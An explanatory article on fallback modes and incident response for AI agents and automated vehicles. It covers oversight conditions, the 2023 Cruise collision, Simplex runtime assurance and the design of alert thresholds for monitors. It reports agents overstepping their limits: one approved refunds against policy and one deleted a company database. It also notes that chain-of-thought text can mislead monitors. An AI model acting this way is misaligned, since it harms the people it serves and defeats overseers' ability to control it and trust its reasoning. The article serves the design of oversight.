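# Fallback and incident-response modes that keep AI systems under human oversight

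## What a fallback mode is and what its overseers need

A fallback mode is a restricted way of operating that a system enters when a person or an automatic check judges its normal operation unsafe or unreliable. Aircraft, industrial plants and automated vehicles have such modes. Software agents, in which a large language model plans a task and carries it out through other software such as a database or a payment system, need them too. A fallback mode is meant to limit the harm a faulty system can do while keeping some useful part of the service running. People must also remain able to see what has happened and decide what happens next. They can easily lose this ability, because the switch that restrains the system can also cut off the displays, records and controls they use to oversee it.

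A retailer might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, checks it against the refund policy and instructs the payment system to pay. One morning a change to the customer database shifts some of the account numbers, and refunds start to reach the wrong people. Nothing crashes, but a clerk in the finance department notices, and her first impulse is to shut the agent down. If she does, the wrong payments stop, but she may no longer be able to tell which of the morning's refunds went to the wrong people or which are still waiting in a queue, and customers with honest claims get no answer.

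The retailer is imaginary, but something similar has happened. DigitalToday, citing CNBC, reports that Suja Viswesan, a vice president for software cybersecurity at IBM, described a customer-service AI agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. She attributed this to automated decisions in unexpected situations, not to a technical defect.

The clerk in the example is the *operator*, the person who supervises the running system and can intervene in it. Her order to restrict the agent is the *trigger*. A trigger can also be a signal or a threshold, such as an alarm that sounds when the names on an order and an account differ. The switch should bring the agent to a *safe state*, a condition in which it can stay for a stated time without causing unacceptable harm. The time limit matters because holding every refund would be acceptable for an afternoon, but after a month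 the delay itself would harm customers still waiting for their money. If staff start issuing refunds by hand, that is a *takeover*, in which a task passes from the automated system to a person.

### Four responses that go by the same name

"Switching it off" can mean any of four things.

| Response | What the refund agent does | What falls to people |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Stops running; unfinished work may vanish with it | Piecing together from outside records what it had done |
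| Pause | Halts between steps and keeps its place in each task | Deciding what to do before the waiting tasks go stale |
| Restricted operation | Carries on with fewer powers, for example without the right to pay | Approving or refusing what it may no longer do alone |
| Manual takeover | Gives up some or all of the refund work | Doing that work |

Shutdown is sometimes the cautious choice, but ending the agent's process doesn't stop payment orders that have already reached the bank. It may also take more than one action. The AI operations experts in DigitalToday's report said that stopping such a system means halting several workflows at the same time. A pause preserves more for the investigation, but circumstances may change before the agent resumes. An agent that looked up an order at eleven and resumes at four may act on outdated information.

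Restricted operation is the fallback mode in the strict sense. The retailer might cap refunds at £20, or put the agent into *propose-only mode*, in which it can analyse and recommend but not act. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance framework by three IBM employees, calls for containment that limits harmful actions without unnecessarily disabling useful functions. An agent that still sorts complaints and drafts replies saves staff work when they have the least time to spare. But it may still have the fault, so somebody has to know which of its outputs to distrust.

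Takeover concerns who does the work, so it can be combined with any of the other responses. For example, staff can pay refunds by hand while the agent is down, on hold or drafting. Takeover also has drawbacks. In its technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, the international standards body ISO (2024) includes both the process and the cost of transferring control, and it lists the side effects of a change of state under a separate heading from its effects. One ordinary drawback is lost context. IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem* quotes Sophie Cheng, marketing chief of the communications vendor Sinch, on the customer who explains a shoe return to a chatbot, then is passed to a human agent and has to explain it again. An operator who takes over forty half-finished refunds without their history has the same problem with each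 one.

### From fault to restart

An incident has six stages: fault, detection, switch, restricted operation, diagnosis and restart. Some invented times for the refund case show how much these stages can differ in length. The database change goes live at 9:00, and from then on one refund in ten reaches the wrong account. The agent answers every message promptly, so a monitor that checks only whether the service is up shows a healthy system. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this silent degradation: the service stays available but its outputs get worse. The clerk detects the problem at 11:20, when she compares two complaints. She orders propose-only mode, and at 11:30 the payment system confirms that it now refuses the agent's instructions. Until she gets that confirmation, she cannot be sure that the switch has worked.

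*Exposure* is the harm that can accumulate between the start of a fault and its containment. At 120 refunds an hour, the retailer's system issued 300 refunds in two and a half hours. Thirty were wrong and, at an average of £40 each, came to £1,200. Only about £80 of that was lost in the ten minutes between detection and containment, so earlier detection would have saved the retailer far more than a faster switch.

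Neither may help when an action is quick and destructive. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, a car-rental software company, deleted a company database in nine seconds. The founder, Jeremy Crane, was monitoring the agent but could not stop it. Only a restriction already in force could have prevented the loss.

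The retailer keeps the agent in restricted operation until the diagnosis is finished. The agent drafts payments and staff check and make them, while someone uses the logs to find out which 30 payments went to the wrong accounts, why, and whether the fault affected anything else. This is possible only if the switch left the logs intact. At restart, the retailer returns the agent's powers, preferably in steps. It corrects the account numbers, reruns the morning's cases in propose-only mode, compares the proposals with what should have happened, and restores the agent's right to pay, starting with small refunds. If the comparison reveals more errors, the retailer goes back to diagnosis.

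### What an operator needs

An operator can be present at every one of these stages and still oversee nothing. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main objective of oversight and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. On its account, the first three also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If a retailer puts a clerk in charge of refunds and then installs a fallback mode that deprives her of any of those three, it can still blame her for what goes wrong, but by that standard she is neither an effective overseer nor morally responsible.

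Causal power means that the operator can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Crane had none as he watched his database disappear. Sterz and colleagues also exclude "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to work, such as a malfunctioning stop button. A fallback mode can create a pseudo-option by accident. For example, if the switch to propose-only mode revokes the agent's payment credentials, and the clerk's command for recalling a payment relies on the same credentials, the recall button will still be on her screen but will no longer work.

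A restriction that exists only in an agent's instructions can also fail because the agent loses the instruction. ICAEW describes the case of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, who had told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting. Her inbox was so large that the agent lost this instruction and began deleting her mail, and she could stop it only by switching off her computer.

An operator has epistemic access when she knows enough about the situation to make decisions that achieve her purpose. She needs to know what the system is doing, what state it is in, which interventions are available and what each would do. Human-factors researchers have a more precise concept for part of this knowledge, *situation awareness*. *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Endsley, 1995) developed it into a model of how people make decisions when conditions keep changing.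 IEEE's *Situational Awareness* lists three levels of situation awareness, which are perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning and projecting their likely future status.

At the first level, the clerk sees that payments are going out and to which accounts. At the second, she understands that the mismatches began with the database change at nine. At the third, she can predict what the queued payments will do and what will happen if she lifts the restriction at two o'clock.

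A careless fallback can undermine each level separately. Khan and colleagues want agents to log their goals, plans, intended tool calls and results, so that deviations become visible before they cause harm. If the retailer's fallback replaces the agent with a simple rule-based program that keeps no such log, the clerk can't see what happens after 11:30. If the log continues but her screen shows "safe mode" without mentioning that refunds under £20 still go out, she sees every payment but misinterprets it. This is *mode confusion*, a false belief about which mode the system is in or what that mode does. And if held payments resume automatically after an hour and nobody has told her, she may understand what the system is doing now but be wrong about what it will do that afternoon.

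Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep removes it. Tedium can too, as when a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles has so little to do that their attention inevitably drifts. Haste alone does not remove it. Someone who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a factory robot would have injured a worker, still counts as self-controlled. Volume threatens the refund clerk's self-control. In propose-only mode, all 120 refunds an hour come to her for approval, which leaves thirty seconds for each, hour after hour. She may well end up approving them by habit, which would defeat the retailer's purpose of putting a human decision behind every payment.

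The remaining condition, fitting intentions, is that the operator wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. This condition can fail without malice. If the clerk's bonus depends on how fast refunds go out, propose-only mode costs her money, so she has a reason to end it early. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar role conflict in a personnel manager who must find the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. They add that people who would have to file a report after overriding a system may decide not to override it. A retailer that requires a written justification for every switch to fallback, but none for leaving the agent alone, gives the clerk a similar reason not to switch.

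These conditions affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight in which a drone crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding is about feelings, and someone who feels ignorant can still act well. But it gives designers reason to suspect that a fallback mode that removes an operator's options may also weaken her sense that she understands the situation.

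The scheme is a conceptual analysis. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough in a given setting, so the scheme cannot settle whether thirty seconds per refund is enough. They also acknowledge that research on whether people can supervise automated systems has produced mixed results. The European Union's AI Act nonetheless requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and the four conditions at least turn that requirement into questions about a particular operator at a particular moment, including just after a switch.

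All of them assume that the operator exists. Shelby, writing about financial firms in the United Kingdom, observes that human oversight is the routine answer when someone asks what happens if an AI system fails. He replies that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". The human path needs staff who remain competent to work without the AI, since manual skill fades with disuse, and who exercise the path often enough to keep it viable. Shelby calls the fallback fictional when a firm has dismantled the manual process or let it deteriorate, regardless of what is in the firm's risk register.

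His paper offers an argument and worked examples but no empirical test. The closest thing to data is a commercial survey of 2,527 executives by Sinch, reported by IT Brew. In it, 74% said their companies had rolled back or cancelled customer-communication agents after a governance failure, and 35% reported a heavier workload for human agents after an AI agent failed. Sinch sells services in this market and the executives were describing their own companies, so the percentages deserve little weight. Even without them, it is plausible that work returns to people when an AI agent fails.

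If a refund takes four minutes by hand, processing 120 an hour requires eight people working without a break. Suppose the retailer had eight before it bought the agent and has since kept three. They can process 45 an hour, so the queue grows by 75 customers every hour. Shelby sees the same danger when a customer-service assistant has a staffed contact centre as its fallback, because the firm is tempted to shrink the centre below the size the fallback requires while the assistant works well. The retailer can pay for the five missing people, or it can choose a fallback that three can sustain, such as holding the less urgent refunds and telling those customers how long they will wait.

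## Choosing a safe state and making sure it can be reached

Propose-only mode is a safe state for the refund agent because a payment can wait for an afternoon. Physical systems are often harder to stop safely. Whether stopping is safe depends on what happens around the system afterwards. A lift with a faulty controller can clamp its brakes and hold its passengers unhurt in the shaft, but an airliner will crash if its flight controls switch off at 10,000 metres, and a car that halts on a motorway can be hit by traffic from behind.

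Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it can respond to a fault by stopping, as a power saw can. They call it *fail-operational* if, like a hospital ventilator, it has to keep working, perhaps less well, until it reaches a place to stop or something else takes over. Many systems are partly both. A nuclear reactor can end its chain reaction within seconds, but its fuel keeps giving off heat and needs cooling for days. A spacecraft that loses track of its orientation has nowhere to stop, so its safe mode keeps the power and the radio link going.

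A fail-safe machine needs a dependable way to cut the power. A fail-operational one needs spare equipment that survives whatever broke the first set, such as a second computer with its own power supply, which costs much more. Designers therefore have a reason to treat stopping as safe and overlook its effects on other people. For example, stalled robotaxis in San Francisco have blocked streets without hitting anyone.

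### Minimal risk condition

A road vehicle's safe state is usually called its *minimal risk condition*. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, defines it as "a stable, stopped condition". A person or an automated driving system may bring the vehicle to this condition after a fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Under the standard, the vehicle may stop in its current path, move out of the active lanes first, or even drive itself back to its depot, depending on what has failed and where.

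The levels differ in who must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. At level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. The system can keep driving for at least several seconds after asking for help, and the person then either drives on or stops the vehicle. At levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. In one of the standard's examples, a level 4 vehicle loses its main electrical supply and reaches that condition on backup power.

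The appropriate safe state for a vehicle depends on its speed and setting. In the examples that accompany BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a definition from the British standards body, a motorway vehicle moves to the hard shoulder while a slow urban shuttle stops at once. Similarly, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a draft for United Nations rules on automated driving, calls for a fully stopped vehicle with its parking brake on but lets the way it reaches that state vary with the situation.

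Damage further limits which safe states a system can choose. In a filing, Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company that General Motors largely owned, ranked malfunctions by how much driving the car could still do after each one.

| Degraded state | What has gone wrong | What the car can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Work normally for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and return to base |
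| 3 | A fault that puts driving or fallback at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually on the secondary system and steer clear of junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Brake quickly to a stop in its own lane |

A car in state 5 may well be doing the best it can, but that doesn't settle whether a stop in a live lane counts as a minimal risk condition. A critique from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that the SAE definition conflates two ideas. The *attainable* condition is the one the vehicle can reach given all its constraints, including those of its driving system. The *expected* condition is the one it ought to reach given only the constraints of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver, human or automated, could get to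 the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected. If a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors, the system may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may again be the best it can do, but the driving system has failed, because the car was still physically able to reach the shoulder.

Without this distinction, the critique argues, level 4 becomes a tautology. A system that could only ever stop in its own lane would always achieve "its" minimal risk condition and so qualify as level 4, and level 3 would cease to exist. The critique proposes that, at a minimum, the vehicle should stop outside the active lanes unless the surroundings or the rest of the vehicle prevent it. It acknowledges that the boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is awkward to draw, since a brake actuator might belong to either. The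 industry is still working on its vocabulary. In December 2025, SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) offered a taxonomy of the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped.

The distinction helps anyone overseeing such vehicles because it prevents a developer from defining the safe state as wherever the vehicle ends up. But a minimum standard that covers only the vehicle's position can mislead people, because moving out of traffic carries its own risks. In October 2023, a Cruise car tried to move out of traffic with a person underneath it.

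### The Cruise collision of October 2023

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, a driverless Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a red light and crossed Market Street in San Francisco. A woman had walked onto the far crosswalk against the signal and paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking and threw her into the taxi's path.

Afterwards, Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise filed both reports in January 2024. According to Exponent, the taxi's software had tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly until they collided, but had not considered the possibility of that collision when planning the taxi's path. It then tracked her only intermittently. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before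 the taxi reached her, the last moment when a brake command could have prevented contact. The command came about half a second later and had slowed the taxi only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph by impact. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

The car then carried out a fallback. After detecting a collision, its software estimated where the impact had occurred from the tracks of nearby objects just before contact. At that point the relevant laser sensors had only the woman's raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car and registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but Cruise had specified a milder response for side impacts, which was to pull over out of active traffic.

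The car ran over the woman with its left front wheel, stopped, and set off again within a tenth of a second. It was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to take it, but a map error mislabelled the edge of that lane and the software rejected the position. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7.7 mph. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. A much cruder check, a fault monitor, detected that the left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, and the resulting degraded state triggered an immediate stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after it first touched her.

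Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The pullover ran as Cruise had designed it, but it used a wrong estimate of where the woman was. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023), which took Cruise's driverless taxis off the road, concluded that the manoeuvre had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. The order does not attribute particular injuries to the dragging.

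Cruise defended the pullover in a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *California suspends Cruise robotaxis, and questions mount* (2023). It said that its cars perform a manoeuvre after a collision to minimise safety risks as far as the driving context allows, and that "this is called achieving a minimal risk condition". The wording of the SAE definition gives this defence some support, because it concerns the risk of a crash, and a car that leaves the traffic lowers that risk even if it drags somebody along. BSI defines the purpose more broadly, as reducing the risk of "a collision or other loss", and an injury to a person already under the car would be a loss. By the Stanford critique's reasoning, too, the car should stay where it is, because a trapped pedestrian is part of its surroundings. Exponent compared the car with an alert human driver, who would have known that the car had hit something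 and would not have driven on without finding out what.

Even if Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona were watching the crash live, they would have had less than nine seconds to understand the scene and stop a manoeuvre that was supposed to be safe. According to an internal interviewer's notes, one of them saw the pedestrian thrown onto the car and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel did not manage to interview either of them, so the notes are weak evidence.

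Regulators depended on a video call to learn what the fallback had done, and they learned about the second movement late. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew of it by the morning of 3 October, including some who briefed officials that day. The briefers planned to let the full video show what had happened, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. The California DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended at the first stop and that it heard about the rest from another agency. Quinn Emanuel judged that Cruise had played or tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The firm did not interview the officials.

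On 7 November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The recall acknowledgement from NHTSA (2023), the federal road-safety regulator, notes that further movement after a crash can injure someone or cause another crash. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation, reports that the defect could appear when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. It also records Cruise's claim that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. By the time the investigation closed, Cruise had ceased business operations and its driving software was no longer in use on public roads.

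### The Simplex architecture

Cruise's fallback relied on the same picture of the road that had just failed. A better design makes the fallback depend as little as possible on components that may have failed, and sets in advance the latest point at which the system can safely switch to it. Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and their colleagues developed such a design for computer-controlled machines in the 1990s and called it the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. *Runtime assurance* is the broader name for methods that check a controller while it runs and override it when necessary.

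A Simplex system has a main controller, which can be arbitrarily complex, and a backup controller simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the system safe from a known set of starting conditions. The main controller might be a neural network that nobody can verify. A monitor switches between the two. It only has to establish that the backup could still keep the system safe after the main controller's command takes effect, so it does not need to judge whether the command is a good one, which may be impossible.

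In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues call a state *recoverable* if the backup can keep the system safe from that state onward, and they call the set of such states the *recoverable region*. A state can be safe at the moment without being recoverable. For example, a car heading for a wall two metres away at 50 mph has not hit anything yet, but no braking system could stop it in time.

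The delay until the next check belongs in the switching condition. Let R be the recoverable region, Δ the time until the monitor checks again, and δ the time a switch takes to have an effect. Let F(t) be the set of all states the system might be in after t seconds if the main controller's proposed command stays in force, allowing for disturbances such as wind. The monitor leaves the main controller in charge only if

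F(t) ⊆ R for every t from 0 to Δ + δ

and otherwise switches to the backup. If the monitor lets the command through now, it will get no other chance to object for Δ seconds, and a further δ will pass before an objection has any effect. The system must still be recoverable at the end of that time. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) uses a simpler version, in which the monitor predicts the state one time interval ahead and passes the command on unaltered if that single state is in the safe set. This is adequate when the interval is short and the switch is nearly instantaneous.

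Finding R is the hard part. Yang and colleagues use *barrier certificates*, which are mathematical proofs that a region has no way out while the backup is in control. A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state. It is positive at every unsafe state and zero or negative throughout the region, and the backup's actions never let it rise above zero. For a car moving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, one such function is

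B = v²/2a − d

The first term is the braking distance, so B is negative when the car has room to spare. While the car brakes, its braking distance and the remaining distance shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. A car that starts braking when B is zero or negative therefore stops at or before the obstacle.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a method that does not require a backup verified in advance. The computer simulates the backup while the system is running, and the system can revert at any time to the most recent trajectory shown to be safe in simulation. Because safety is checked during operation instead of at design time, the computer needs enough power to finish each simulation in time.

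### What it costs to wait for a person

The braking car shows how much the delay matters. At 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), with brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second every second, the car's braking distance is 15²/(2 × 6), or 18.75 metres. If the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds and the switch and the brakes need another 0.3, the car can travel 7.5 metres before it starts to slow, so the monitor has to intervene when the obstacle is about 26 metres away. If the obstacle is 28 metres away, the monitor can let the main controller continue, because at the next check the car will be 25 metres away and will need only 23.25 metres to stop (4.5 before the brakes act and 18.75 while braking). If the obstacle is 26 metres away, the monitor has to intervene immediately, because waiting for the next check would leave only 23 metres.

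If a warning to a person replaces the automatic switch, and that person takes three seconds to notice it, understand it and brake, the car covers 45 metres before it starts to slow. It needs about 64 metres in all to stop.

| Delay before braking | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 7.5 m | 18.75 m | 26.25 m |
| 3 seconds | 45 m | 18.75 m | 63.75 m |

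The brakes are the same in both rows, so a designer who wants a human to decide before the car brakes must either provide sensors that reliably detect obstacles more than twice as far away or reduce the speed. With 26 metres of warning and a three-second delay, the car could travel at no more than about 7.3 metres per second, roughly half its original speed.

Three seconds is a fairly optimistic assumption. Exponent put reaction times to unexpected hazards at night at two to three seconds for people who were already driving, whereas the person in a level 3 car may have been reading. That is why the SAE standard has a level 3 system keep driving after it requests a takeover, so the system must stay recoverable throughout the wait. Human overseers may have to let the machine make fast decisions within limits that people set beforehand, while keeping the final say on slower ones.

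### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, in service on F-16 fighters since 2014, applies the same logic, except that the main controller nobody can verify is the pilot. A pilot can pass out when hard turns drain blood from his brain, and he may lose track of the ground while busy with a target.

An onboard computer keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives a predicted trajectory that intersects the terrain as an example of a boundary violation a monitor can look for. The system intervenes only when the recovery path would no longer clear the ground by a set margin. It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control as soon as the aircraft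 is clear.

An idealised example shows how late the system can intervene. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. Ignoring the time it takes to roll upright, a pull-up at five times gravity uses about 140 metres. A pilot who needed three seconds to react to an alarm would use another 300. Fighter pilots train and fight within those 300 metres, so a system that intervened there would keep interrupting safe flights, and its users would soon want it switched off. The designers avoided most of that interference by making the system wait until a person could hardly act in time.

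The pilot can override the recovery. This doesn't weaken the protection in the most important case, when the pilot is unconscious and can't use the override. A conscious pilot may have information that the computer lacks, for example that the terrain map is wrong. The risk is that a pilot who is awake but disoriented will fight a recovery that would have saved him. The Air Force accepted that risk and kept the pilot's authority.

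This backup has a simpler task than Cruise's did, because pulling up is nearly always right when the ground is close. The system has one manoeuvre and only needs to time it. After a collision, Cruise's software had to choose between staying put and driving on, and either could be dangerous if the situation called for the other.

### Where the guarantee ends

A proof that a backup controller is safe applies to the real machine only if the model behind it is accurate enough. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car in the earlier example by only 3 metres per second each second, it needs 45 metres to stop, including its half-second delay. A monitor that still assumes dry tarmac won't trigger the brakes until only 26 metres remain. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that the original architecture copes well with software failures, but that a physical failure can change how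 the machine responds, so a backup designed for the intact machine may not work on the damaged one. Their modified design addresses software and physical failures that occur together.

The monitor also needs an accurate estimate of the system's state. In the Cruise collision, even a flawless rule for choosing between the two responses would have gone wrong, because its input gave the wrong position for the pedestrian. Designers can reduce this dependence by giving the monitor its own sensors, or by choosing a default that does little harm when the estimate is poor. Staying stationary after contact with an unidentified object is such a default on a city street, but not on a level crossing.

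Industrial plants raise similar problems. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. The document lists process models that drift over time and the bypassing of safety processes among the significant risks of adding AI to these systems. Either can undermine runtime assurance. For instance, if a cooling system slowly clogs, a model that learned its behaviour when it was clean will overestimate how quickly the plant can cool down, and the monitor will switch to the backup too late. A bypass is worse, because there may be no working backup even if the monitor switches on time. Someone has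 to keep comparing the model with the plant and checking that the backup is still connected.

Even a sound guarantee may not cover everything the operator cares about. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work concentrates on the vehicle itself, for example avoiding collisions and staying on drivable ground. It instead examines whether a high-level command leaves the mission feasible, meaning the vehicle can still complete its checkpoints, keep out of restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. These conditions look more like those a business would set for a software agent.

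Software agents, though, rarely have what Simplex needs, because no equation describes how a customer database, a mail server and a payment system will respond to an agent's next action. The constraints are often written instructions to the agent, and *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompts are not enforceable constraints. According to the paper, even with an external checker, the generative model is only a source of proposals, which a separate decision process has to govern. The paper distinguishes rules about the content of an output from structural constraints, such as a capacity limit, which must hold throughout the operation. It is conceptual and does not show that such a decision process works for an open-ended agent, but its distinction between the two kinds of constraint helps identify the parts of an agent's work where something like a recoverable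 region exists.

Refunds are one of those parts. Suppose the retailer's payment system holds every refund for three hours, and staff can cancel a held refund without going through the agent. In the earlier timeline, the fault began at 9:00 and the restriction took effect at 11:30. All thirty wrong refunds would still have been on hold then. The first would have been released at noon, so the retailer would have had half an hour to cancel it and longer for the rest. The hold does for the refund agent what stopping distance does for the car, but it makes every honest customer wait three hours. It also has to be longer than the time people take to notice a fault. If the clerk had compared her two complaints at one o'clock instead, the first hour's wrong refunds would already have been paid out.

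This works because a refund is a single kind of action that staff can undo within a known interval. An agent that also writes to customers, edits records and runs code has effects with no such interval. Stopping it partway through a database move may leave some accounts in the old system and others in the new, and the procedure for undoing the move may be no better tested than the agent. When PocketOS's coding agent deleted its database, a recoverable state would have required an intact copy stored where the agent could not delete it.

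## Detecting trouble and triggering the switch

A safe state only helps if something triggers the switch to it. Unlike with the braking car, a monitor can rarely calculate the last safe moment to switch a software agent, so evidence that something has already gone wrong usually has to trigger the switch. That evidence is often ambiguous, and someone has to decide in advance how much is enough to act on.

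### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a hard limit. The retailer's payment system could refuse any refund above £200 and suspend the agent once its refunds exceed £5,000 in an hour. Such limits take effect immediately, and operators can predict exactly when they will trip. But they catch only harm that is large or fast. The thirty wrong refunds in the earlier example would have triggered neither limit. They averaged £40, and 120 refunds of that size in an hour total £4,800, whether they are correct or not.

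An anomaly score measures how far current behaviour departs from a recorded pattern, such as the usual share of a retailer's refunds that go to accounts the customer has never used. It can catch faults that nobody foresaw. But it also rises in the week after Christmas, when thousands of people return presents, and stays low for any fault that was already there when the retailer recorded the pattern.

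Some harm is visible only across several steps. Changing a customer's bank details and paying a refund are each routine, but an agent that changes the details, pays the refund, and then changes the details back may be carrying out a theft for whoever wrote the complaint. A monitor that reads the whole sequence, usually a second language model, can detect this. Many such monitors also read the agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before acting. This text can reveal a plan before the agent does any damage, but it can also mislead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, some of it from the AI company Anthropic, in which a model's chain of thought did not always reflect its real motivations or goals.

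Reports from outsiders can also trigger the switch. Customers, suppliers and other companies see effects that the operator's instruments miss, and a fault in the system can't stop them from reporting what they see. But their reports usually come after the harm, and may reach someone who doesn't recognise what they mean. The retailer's clerk spotted the fault because she could compare two complaints. If the complaints had gone to different clerks, each might have corrected one payment without noticing the fault.

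Finally, an operator can order the switch on her own judgement, without waiting for a measurement to cross a threshold. She may also know things that no monitor records, for example that colleagues changed the database that morning. But she has to take signs of trouble seriously and be willing to answer for a stoppage that turns out to be unnecessary.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a bank's customer-service agent handles 100,000 sessions a day and does something harmful in 10 of them. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it flags 9.5 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged sessions is harmful.

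The arithmetic is general. Let b be the share of sessions that are harmful, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are real is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

When harmful sessions are this rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alerts that are real much more than catching more harmful sessions does. If the monitor caught all ten, that share would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. If it instead wrongly flagged a tenth as many harmless sessions, the share would rise to 8.7%.

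Most monitors produce a score, and the people who run them choose how high it must be to raise an alert. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more harmful sessions, as these invented settings show.

| Threshold | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Missed per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
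| Medium | 80% | 0.1% | 2 | 100 | 7% |
| High | 50% | 0.01% | 5 | 10 | 33% |

If each alert takes five minutes to check, the low threshold requires 84 hours of checking a day, enough to occupy more than ten people. The high threshold requires just over an hour but misses half the harmful sessions.

Filling in this table for a real system requires knowing how many harmful sessions the monitor missed. Missed sessions raise no alerts, so someone has to search old records for them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, did this after an incident of its own in July 2026. It scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

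### Two-stage review and graded responses

The bank can keep the low threshold if an automated system reviews the alerts before a person does. In a two-stage review, a monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes what it flags to a slower, more careful one. tbreak, a technology news site, describes such a system at OpenAI, in which classifiers that work on a model's internal signals flag possible trouble and automated investigators then examine the model's actions and reasoning.

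Suppose the bank's second stage keeps 90% of the real alerts and clears 99% of the false ones. Staff then receive about 19 alerts a day, nearly half of them real, and can check them in an hour and a half. The overall catch rate falls from 95% to 85.5%, because the second stage wrongly clears some of the harmful sessions that the first one flagged. These figures also hold only if whatever misleads the first stage doesn't mislead the second. If both rely on the same chain of thought, a false but plausible explanation in it could mislead both.

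Staff don't have to finish checking before the bank does anything. Whether to act on an alert depends on the cost of acting by mistake. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, B the harm that a response prevents if it is, and C the cost of the response if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (B + C)

If stopping a harmful session prevents £1,000 of harm, and holding a harmless one for a few minutes costs the bank £1 in annoyance, a pause is worthwhile when the alert has at least a 0.1% chance of being real. For first-stage alerts the chance is just under 1%, so the bank can pause every flagged session before anyone has looked at it. This would prevent £9,500 of harm a day, at a cost of about £1,000 in needless pauses.

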